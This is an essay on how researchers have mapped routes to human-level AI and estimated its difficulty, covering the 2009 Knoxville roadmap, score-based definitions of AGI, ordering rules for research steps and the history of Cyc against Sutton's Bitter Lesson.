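In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a shared roadmap. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that they began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the participants also struggled to agree on a direction, because each favoured a roadmap that suited their own design.

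The group chose the full breadth of human cognitive ability as its end point. It borrowed a practical criterion from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who held that human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson wanted a single system that could learn any of these jobs. The group took the abilities of a newborn child as its starting point, much as Turing had done.

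John Laird and Robert Wray had already listed requirements for a general system and its environment, and the group adopted their list with small changes. Eight items describe the environment, the tasks and the agent. For example, other agents must affect the outcome, and the agent must exist continually with limited computing resources. Twelve more describe the agent's design, which must let it take on new tasks without reprogramming, hold beliefs about things it can't currently perceive, and learn while it operates. Laird and Wray warned that a design meeting some of these requirements can't necessarily be extended to meet the rest. Any roadmap has the same problem, since a method that reaches one milestone may be useless for the next.

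The group then drew a map with two axes. The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood, from sensing and moving (up to age two) to abstract deduction (from adolescence). The horizontal axis uses three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised a child's social surroundings: turning speech into silent thought, doing with help what one can't yet do alone, and using cultural tools such as books and calculators. Unlike Piaget's stages, Vygotsky's ideas don't obviously come in order, since a toddler looking at a picture book with a parent already has both help and tools. This makes a position on the horizontal axis hard to interpret.

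Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. They left these unordered because robotics groups tend to start with perception and movement, while groups that work on logic start with language and inference. The resulting roadmap had milestones but no route between them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the organisers were disappointed and compared their task to climbing a mountain range, where the easiest path is hard to identify from the bottom.

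The group proposed a rule of thumb that a system that did well on tasks from a quarter of the competence areas, in several different settings, would represent interesting progress. Doing well in half of the areas would be very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent the system would have almost reached AGI.

### The scenarios and today's systems

Each milestone is a scenario, which consists of an environment and the tasks a system must perform in it. The article announces seven scenarios but describes six, one of which has a robot version and a virtual version. Most of the evidence below comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which graded OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 on ten groups of abilities worth ten points each.

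General video-game learning requires a system to master games its designers have never seen, using the picture and sound as input and operating the controls. A related test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed at it earlier in 2026. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and completed the first level. On the next level it discovered that it could move the axis, but then invented rules about punching holes, and it scored 0.15 per cent for the game. ARC Prize concluded that passing an early level does not reliably show understanding, because a model can pass with a mistaken idea and then rely on it in the next level.

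OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that it scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. So a current system comes close to meeting the scenario for small puzzle games. The Knoxville group also had in mind flight simulators and three-dimensional shooting games, which require fast reactions to video and sound.

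The reading scenario follows the school curriculum from picture books to judging an author's purpose. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing, but only two of the four points for visual perception, which a reader of picture books needs to recognise the characters in the illustrations. In the scene-comprehension scenario, a system retells a film in words or turns a story into a film. GPT-5 earned two of three points for generating images and video, but only one of four for visual working memory, which includes answering questions about long films.

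The preschool scenario includes a classic test of whether a child understands what other people believe. Ben moves a red ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the system must say where Sam thinks the ball is. GPT-5 earned full marks on questions of this kind. Another preschool task requires a robot to recall events from times when its rewards were unusually large or small. GPT-5 would probably fail this task, because it scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

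The school scenario places a virtual student in a real high-school class, where it has to advance through a textbook from basic concepts, get along with classmates, and preferably help them learn. An exam result doesn't show whether a system can do any of this. GPT-5, for example, earned full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but it had learned the subject before the test.

In the Wozniak test, named after a co-founder of Apple, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, so a system could score 100 per cent and still fail the Wozniak test. Nilsson's criterion is based on paid jobs, many of which are physical, but it is unclear whether it requires physical skills.

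Gruetzemacher and Paradice looked back at the roadmap after a decade and found impressive advances in game-playing and reading, which they counted as more than half of it. They thought it was debatable how much of this was true progress, but still judged the roadmap a much better guide than forecasts had been. However, it was a poor guide to the order in which capabilities would arrive. GPT-5 can do calculus, which belongs to Piaget's last stage, but cannot store a memory of yesterday's conversation, which a preschool child can do.

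### Roadmaps that commit to a route

The Knoxville group wanted a map that any research programme could use. Other roadmaps divide a single approach into steps. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed to copy a human brain by scanning it, turning the scan into a model and running it on a computer. They distinguished eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. A model of individual neurons and their connections would need about 8,000 terabytes of storage, while one that also tracked metabolism would need about a million. Nobody knows which level is sufficient, so the size of the task is uncertain even though the steps are clear.

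Eight thousand terabytes is 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about ten million times the genome bound. It is so large because an emulation copies everything in an adult brain, including what the person has learned, without compressing it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reassesses the field's progress in recording brain activity, mapping connections and building simulations. By then researchers had mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

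*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, proposes training a machine in stages. In a simulated world, a teacher sets tasks in simple language, rewards success, and builds harder tasks on the skills already learned. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say this roadmap gives the only complete description of how to train an AGI agent, but object that it makes no concrete proposals for the harder tasks, some of which would be critical to the agent.

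*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, has twelve steps. The first is a system that learns continually from a stream of data, and later steps add the ability to act and to plan. Developers of language models went in nearly the opposite order. Their systems gained broad knowledge and mathematical skill while still unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Both routes must eventually include continual learning, but in the Alberta Plan a failure to achieve it would hold up all the later steps.

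In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed developing a single architecture in six areas at once, including robotics, genomics, dialogue and theorem proving, because they thought that working on one area at a time would endanger the system's generality. They acknowledged that it is hard to predict how long such projects will take, but projected that the work could take a decade or less. That decade ended in 2024, and the 2025 update of Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" still rated the best systems as only "emerging" AGI, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*.

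OpenAI has set dates for results without specifying the steps to reach them. Its goals were an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the outcome, so its claim is much weaker evidence than passing a test that outsiders had set in advance. To reach the researcher goal, a system would have to handle longer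 tasks and also choose what to investigate, which people still do at the intern stage.

### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* measures progress towards AGI as a percentage. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and grouping together the tests on which the same people did well or badly. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

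| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but that trend is a poor basis for predicting when it will reach 100. Most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning, and abilities that GPT-4 lacked because it could not process images or sound. Neither model could store long-term memories at all, which the definition paper describes as perhaps the most significant bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* therefore classifies the missing points by what earning them would require: routine engineering,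 a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the introduction of pretrained transformers. These categories are closer to a difficulty estimate than the score is, though they rest on judgement.

Because the list comes from psychology, nobody can quietly drop an ability after a model fails at it. Aguilera Briones credits the definition for this, but notes that it doesn't specify whether a system may pass by only responding to prompts or must also act on its own.

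Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. In the discussion under a 2011 blog post, Ben Goertzel gave verbal analogies as an example. People who solve them well tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved them reasonably well at the time could do nothing else useful. An hour-long test can reveal a lot about a person because of such correlations. A machine may need a separate test for each ability, and passing one may show little more than that it can do the tasks in that test.

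Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing schemes lack robust comparisons with people. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties, but not the same ten. It includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and measures speed separately. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. The system's profile would then show the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

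They treat a score above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score that high on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true proportion would be higher, but a typical person would still fall below the median on at least one faculty and so not meet this condition. The comparison group also matters. Todd notes that "Levels of AGI" compares systems with people skilled at each task, because employers hire specialists rather than random adults.

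Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are mostly missing. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to create new tests. The framework evaluates a whole system, including its tools, and its designers concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same games show how much tools can affect a score.

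### Whether the parts add up

The total in the table depends on how people divide the mind into abilities. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability instead of two, GPT-5 would average 20 per cent on it, and its total across nine equally weighted abilities would rise from 57 to 61 per cent.

A plain average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed. He doubts that a system which can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* also warns that a model could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

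Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

M_p = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. Its limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two abilities at 100 and 25 per cent, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40 per cent. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The 58 per cent is GPT-5's total in an earlier version of the scores.

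The two models rank in the same order on both measures, but their distance to AGI looks very different. In a simulation, Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30 per cent. This added only three points to the ordinary average but lifted the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. If the geometric mean, the stricter measure, is right, researchers should work on memory before anything else.

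However, the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. GPT-5 gets 16 per cent only because the calculation replaces its zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1 per cent would give about 39 per cent, although a test could hardly distinguish 1 per cent from zero. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because harder or easier puzzles would have given different percentages.

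How much one ability compensates for another depends on the task, so no formula can determine it. Developers already make up for missing long-term memory by giving models very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion" and predicts that it will fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience. An experiment could test this by giving systems with and without such workarounds projects of increasing length and recording the length at which their results diverge.

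### Goertzel's objection to partial progress

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) question an assumption behind every kind of average, that a half-finished AGI would show some of the abilities of a finished one. They imagine an AGI that needs ten components working together. With eight in place it might be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might do hardly anything. They call this dependence between components cognitive synergy.

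They then assume, more strongly, that for any task some much simpler program outperforms the unfinished AGI. This could happen if components built to cooperate are harder to make than components that work alone. Any test of partial progress would then favour the simple program. If they are right, test results don't show whether a project is on the right path. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concluded that recognising a finished AGI might be fairly straightforward, for example by sending a robot through university, while measures of partial progress remained controversial.

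Goertzel and Wigmore say that they have proved nothing. Their argument also implies that a nearly complete project and one that will never work could produce the same disappointing results. Someone who accepts it therefore needs a reason other than those results to believe in a design, such as a theory of how the components will work together.

Language models are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Scores rose in seven of the ten domains between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and both models were useful without long-term memory storage. When a reader suggested measuring progress by text compression, Goertzel replied that tweaking existing compressors could bring moderate gains, but that nothing between those gains and a humanlike mind might be feasible. Language models later filled much of that gap, improving at compression and problem-solving together.

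A weaker version of the 2011 argument still holds. The score's domains are kinds of behaviour, whereas the argument is about the components that produce it. One missing component could limit several abilities at once, and adding it could raise them all suddenly. A smooth rise in the total so far therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining points will come at the same rate.

### Several paths on one map

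Gruetzemacher and Paradice concluded that a single road was the wrong picture. They propose a network of interconnected paths, with one layer for technologies and another for milestones. Fifteen to twenty experts would draw it in four half-day sessions:

1. They identify the main technologies behind current AI and the recent milestones of each.
2. They describe different visions of AGI. One group then works forward from the present, while another works backward from those visions.
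3. They connect the two sets of results, vote on what matters most and look for gaps.
4. They settle the final paths and attach milestones to them.

For each technology, the experts write what it requires on one side of a sheet and what it leads to on the other, then join the sheets with ribbon. If an item is too vague to judge, they can break it into smaller parts. When the proposal appeared, it had been through one development workshop with early-career researchers, so it describes a procedure but does not yet include a map.

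Mapping several paths can change a difficulty estimate considerably. If a path has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With three such paths, the chance that at least one works is about 29 per cent if they fail independently. Paths that share a step, such as continual learning, will tend to fail together, and a network shows these shared steps more clearly than separate roadmaps do.

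The experts can include only routes to AGI that at least one of them thinks of, and their votes remove the unpopular ones. The 2009 scenarios drew on child development, robotics and video games, and none involved training a network to predict enormous amounts of text.

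## Using difficulty estimates to choose what to work on

A team with a roadmap still has to decide which step to attempt first. The best order depends on how much time and money each step takes, how likely it is to succeed, and whether the steps are alternative routes to the goal or are all required. Rough estimates can be enough to settle the order, even when they are not precise enough to predict when the work will end.

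### Alternative routes and necessary parts

Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane analysed the choice between alternatives in 1975, using the example of a treasure hunter who wants only one chest. Suppose that route 1 costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, and route 2 costs c₂ and succeeds with probability p₂. A team that starts with route 1 pays for route 2 only if route 1 fails, so its average cost is c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂. In the reverse order, the average is c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first total is smaller exactly when

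p₁ / c₁ > p₂ / c₂,

so the team should begin with the route that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost. This isn't always the most promising route. One that costs 10 and works 20 per cent of the time should come before one that costs 40 and works 60 per cent of the time, because the average cost is 42 in that order and 44 in the other.

A different rule applies when the goal requires every part, because the team can stop at the first failure. Suppose that part A costs 10 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while part B costs 20 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The average costs are

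- starting with A: 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28
- starting with B: 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22.

Suppose a project needs two parts, A and B. A costs 10 and has a 10% chance of failing, while B costs 20 and has an 80% chance of failing. The team should start with B, because B usually fails and the team then never pays for A. In general, the team should start with the part that has the lowest ratio of cost to failure probability, which is 10 / 0.1 = 100 for A and 20 / 0.8 = 25 for B. If A and B were alternative routes, so that only one had to succeed, the team should start with A, at an average cost of 12 rather than 28.

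Both parts succeed in 18 per cent of cases whichever comes first, so the right order only reduces the cost of failure. Starting with A can also mislead a funder, because finishing it completes half the parts but raises the project's chance of success only from 18 to 20 per cent. The estimates can be quite inaccurate without changing the choice, since B should come first as long as its chance of success is below 80 per cent.

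Often one step has to precede another. Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, gave an algorithm that finds the best order under any such constraints. A step that achieves nothing by itself may still be the best one to take first. For example, a tool might take 10 units of effort to build and make possible a route that takes another 10 and works 60 per cent of the time. Together they have a ratio of success probability to effort of 0.6 / 20 = 0.03, which is higher than the 0.02 of an unrelated route that takes 10 units and works 20 per cent of the time.

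The best order of steps can be hard to compute. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that finding it is NP-hard when routes share steps in a general network instead of branching like a tree. It is also NP-hard, even if every step is certain to succeed, when the network mixes alternatives with necessary parts, as any map of several paths to AGI does. But a dozen steps have only about 479 million possible orders, which a computer can check, so for a plan of that size bad estimates are a bigger problem than the computation.

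These rules also treat all successes as equally valuable. The economist Martin Weitzman gives an example where their values differ. A company can research two processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth about 55 and omega alone about 20. But if the company makes the best choice after seeing the first result, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need to research alpha, and if it fails, the company can still do so. It can therefore be better to try a risky subproblem first if there is a safe fallback, though the advantage here is less than 1 per cent.

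### When nobody knows the cost

For many research problems, people don't know how many resources they will need, even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such problems, and his examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence. In the model, each problem has a difficulty D. Spending D units of resources solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing.

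If we are unsure of the order of magnitude of D, our probability should be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. A log-uniform prior makes the spread exactly even between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time we have spent z units is then

ln(z / x) / ln(y / x).

With limits of 10² and 10⁶ units, each doubling of the total has a chance of ln 2 / ln 10⁴, or about 7.5 per cent, of solving the problem. Going from 100 to 200 units is as likely to succeed as going from 400,000 to 800,000, but takes 1/4,000 as many additional units.

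These are the chances before anyone starts work. A failed attempt shows that D is higher than the amount spent, so the remaining probability has to fit into the part of the range above it:

| Units spent without success | Chance of success in the next doubling | Chance of success from the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 1 in 920 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 1 in 46,000 |
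| 100,000 | 30% | 1 in 230,000 |

After each failed doubling, the next is more likely to succeed but takes more units, so the value of one more unit falls through most of the range. Suppose two equally valuable subproblems both have this prior, and researchers have spent 100,000 units on the first and 1,000 on the second. Another 1,000 units would have a 0.4 per cent chance of solving the first and a 10 per cent chance of solving the second.

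The middle column rises because the model assumes that a million units will certainly be enough. If there is also an even chance that the problem is impossible, the next doubling's chance of success is only 3.8 per cent at the start and 6 per cent after 100,000 units. An alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives every doubling the same chance of success however many attempts have failed. In the discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, one reader doubted the reasons for choosing that distribution and asked for real examples. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that defining the value of the next unit of resources doesn't require assuming logarithmic returns.

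Cotton-Barratt presents the model as a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem. It works badly for a project that combines an unknown part with a large, predictable one, because the whole project can't take less effort than the predictable part. Dividing a problem into sub-questions may not help much either, since one of them may account for nearly all the difficulty. In that case, we can't infer much about the rest from the effort needed to answer the first few.

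### Subproblems that contain the whole

AI researchers call a problem AI-complete if a full solution would require human-level AI. The name imitates "NP-complete", a close relative of "NP-hard". If someone could turn a full solution to subproblem S into an AGI at an extra cost of e, then

cost(AGI) ≤ cost(S) + e, and so cost(S) ≥ cost(AGI) − e.

When e is small, S is almost as hard as the whole problem. A roadmap that begins with an AI-complete step only restates the problem, and we shouldn't expect that step to be an easy way to test the rest of the plan.

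Understanding language is the usual example. Computer scientist Douglas Lenat's *CYC* (1995) compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending in "advocated violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second, but grammar doesn't determine this. Lenat held that word statistics don't either, and that the task is trivial for anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators. Since such questions can concern anything in the world, full understanding seems to require general knowledge.

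Unlike NP-completeness, AI-completeness has no accepted mathematical definition, and nobody proves that a task is AI-complete. The label also concerns full solutions, while a partial solution may take little work and still be useful. Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences like Lenat's, and tests built from them seemed to require common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others acknowledged that language models had scored above 90 per cent on these tests by 2019. Those models were far from AGI, so the tests were not AI-complete, even if full language understanding is.

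### Lenat's estimate of common sense

Lenat thought machine learning faced the same difficulty as language, because people learn at the edge of what they already know. His own programs had convinced him of this. As Yuxi Liu recounts in *Cyc* (2025), the Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and rediscovered prime numbers before it got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb, and helped Lenat win a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. But it too ran out of interesting discoveries. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge.

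*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) made the same diagnosis for AI as a whole. Machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. Each seemed to need the others first, so Lenat's team decided to write the knowledge by hand in a formal language that a program could reason with. Lenat called this stage "priming the pump." Once the program, Cyc, had enough knowledge, it was meant to learn by reading, and later by doing experiments.

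His approach was almost the opposite of Turing's child machine, which was to start with little and learn the rest. It depended on a difficulty estimate, because writing down common sense by hand makes sense only if the amount is manageable. According to Liu, the team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988, one of each kind, and 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying and editing the first 400. Most articles were a paragraph long, and a paragraph took about one person-day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a staff of 20.

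Within five years the team decided it had chosen the wrong text. Cyc needed the facts everyone knows, which encyclopedias leave out. Lenat's examples include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. No one had listed these facts, so the team couldn't count them and needed another way to estimate the total.

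Liu lists several estimates collected by Lenat and others, which seemed to agree on about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Marvin Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour. A third estimate was based on the assumption that each of a trillion brain cells links two concepts, which requires a million concepts because they form 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² pairs.

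The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Nobody had measured the 30 concepts per article or the four per hour. Twenty-one years contain about 123,000 waking hours at 16 a day, which lowers Minsky's total to about half a million. The third method gives about 300,000 if it uses 86 billion neurons instead of a trillion cells. These corrections change the totals by a factor of about three at most. The larger uncertainty was how many facts about those concepts Cyc would need before it could learn by itself.

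### The cost of Cyc, and the threshold it never reached

By 1995 the team had entered about a million assertions, using 100,000 concepts, in 100 person-years. Lenat wrote that he had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", but that he now had very high hopes for learning and language understanding within ten years. Liu puts the later totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The team therefore entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year at first and 15,000 over the whole project. For this repetitive part of the work, the early rate was a good guide to the labor needed later.

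Estimates of the threshold, by contrast, differed by a factor of up to 500, so it was the kind of unknown that Cotton-Barratt's model describes. In 1995 Lenat described a million axioms as the critical mass he had planned for. But around 1990, by Liu's account, the team had said that a million assertions covered 0.1 per cent of common sense, and that the pump would need 10 to 50 per cent. That implies 100 to 500 million assertions, or 10,000 to 50,000 person-years at the 1995 rate. A 1991 magazine report put the threshold at 10 million. In 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to know as much as a typical person at 100 million, which he hoped to reach by 2007 with help from the public.

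A count of facts also depends on how the system stores them. Cyc knew of about a thousand occupations. Lenat explained that it could store one general rule that occupations are mostly separate, or about a million specific ones such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." He called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Any description length similarly depends on the language used. This dependence makes the number of assertions a poor milestone, because a team that finds a better general rule makes progress while its total falls.

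The original estimate also left out the work of drawing conclusions. Lenat had assumed that intelligence needs knowledge but no sophisticated new control structure. But a general reasoning program was too slow for millions of assertions, so the team eventually added more than 1,000 specialised ones. In 2010 the team switched off the most general program because the system ran faster without it.

The ordering rule for necessary parts suggests testing learning before building the knowledge base. Suppose that the knowledge base takes 100 person-years and has a 90 per cent chance of success, and that a small experiment on learning takes 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of a good result. If work stops when the first step fails, building the knowledge base first takes 109 person-years on average, and running the experiment first takes 60. Lenat could have replied that a small experiment would not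 be a fair test, because he believed that the power comes from breadth of knowledge. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument about cognitive synergy supports the same reply.

But the pump theory did imply that new knowledge should become cheaper to add, which the team could measure along the way. Liu estimates that each assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. He considers two explanations for the drop. The pump may have begun to work, or later assertions may have come from business rules that companies had already written down, which are easier to encode. Either way, twenty years without a fall in cost was a strong reason to doubt the original plan.

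Lenat declared Cyc's knowledge base largely complete in 2016. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes plans to sell it to banks and a project with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask in English for patients who met certain conditions, and the system would find them and show its reasoning. But Cyc still couldn't learn by reading, because that required the language understanding that its common sense was meant to make possible. In a 2006 test that Liu cites, only about half of the sentences Cyc extracted from text were correct. In his last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, Lenat reported that people still checked each axiom by hand.

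### Verdicts on Cyc

Liu concludes that Cyc failed as a route to AGI and became an ordinary supplier of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules. He found detailed reports of only two applications, the clinic and a database on terrorism. In both, users chose from interpretations that Cyc suggested instead of relying on it to understand free text. He also quotes Davis and Marcus, who sympathise with the logical approach but found too little published evidence to judge Cyc either way. Their assessment is fair for Cyc's commonsense reasoning, but the prediction that it would learn by itself is easier to judge because Lenat set dates for it that have passed.

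The best argument for Cyc is that its knowledge was reusable. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland project needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of Cyc's total, and that 95 per cent of the assertions it used were already in Cyc. If so, general knowledge saved the clinic a great deal of work. But no outsider checked the figure, and some former employees suspected that specialised solutions would have served many clients just as well.

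Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Some researchers still want what Cyc was supposed to provide. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource as a persistent goal in AI. Its 32 signatories include Michael Witbrock, formerly a senior figure at Lenat's company. A shared resource can be worth building even if it never starts to learn by itself, so Cyc's failure as a route to AGI is only weak evidence against this plan.

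### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton argued for the opposite choice in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. He argued that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes the system less able to benefit from faster computers. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

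Sutton's argument depends on how two growth rates compare, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many facts common sense contains. By Liu's figures, Cyc's knowledge base doubled about every six years. Training compute, growing 3.6-fold a year as reported earlier, doubles about every six and a half months. If performance depends on either quantity, the method that relies on computation will eventually perform better, even if it starts out much worse.

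The word "eventually" matters to anyone choosing a project. The fastest computers of 1984 performed roughly 10⁹ operations per second. At that speed, GPT-3's training, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, would have lasted about ten million years. Lenat could not have trained such a model, and the general methods he knew had disappointed him. One of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, was a search program that worked only on small, tidy problems. Lenat took this as evidence for adding knowledge, whereas Sutton would say that such methods needed more computation. Both readings fitted the evidence of 1984. Sutton's examples also come from fields where a general method finally won, so the lesson looks clearer than it did to people who had to choose in advance.

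The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for example, succeed partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. He also objected that the networks need far more data than people do, and that computers were no longer improving as fast as they once had. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued that the choice depends on how much data is available. With plenty of data, a general method can learn what designers would otherwise build in, but when data is scarce, designers have to supply that knowledge themselves.

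A 2020 experiment at Google supports both Sutton and Welling. Researchers trained transformers on images, without most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in assumptions therefore helped until there was enough data to replace them. Choosing a subproblem then involves estimating how soon enough data and computation will be available, and comparing that with how long the hand-built alternative would take.

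Language models are general learners that improve with computation, but they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people have written down what they know. kmeisthax, a commenter on Hacker News, argues that they therefore share Cyc's mistake of adding knowledge in the hope of generality. The comparison overlooks a large difference in labour, since people wrote most of that text for other reasons and nobody had to translate it into logic. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models use both massive computation and a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Lenat's last paper proposed combining language models with Cyc by having them translate English into Cyc's formal language. In 1984 he had postponed learning until the knowledge base was ready, but under this proposal learning would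 help to fill it.

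## How well estimates of the whole problem have done

The dates Lenat set for Cyc passed without the results he expected. Many others have predicted when human-level AI as a whole would arrive, mostly by professional judgement rather than by counting bits or operations. These predictions go back about seventy years, and many of their dates have passed.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". Their plan amounted to less than two person-years of work, whereas Turing had estimated that programming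 the imitation game would take 3,000.

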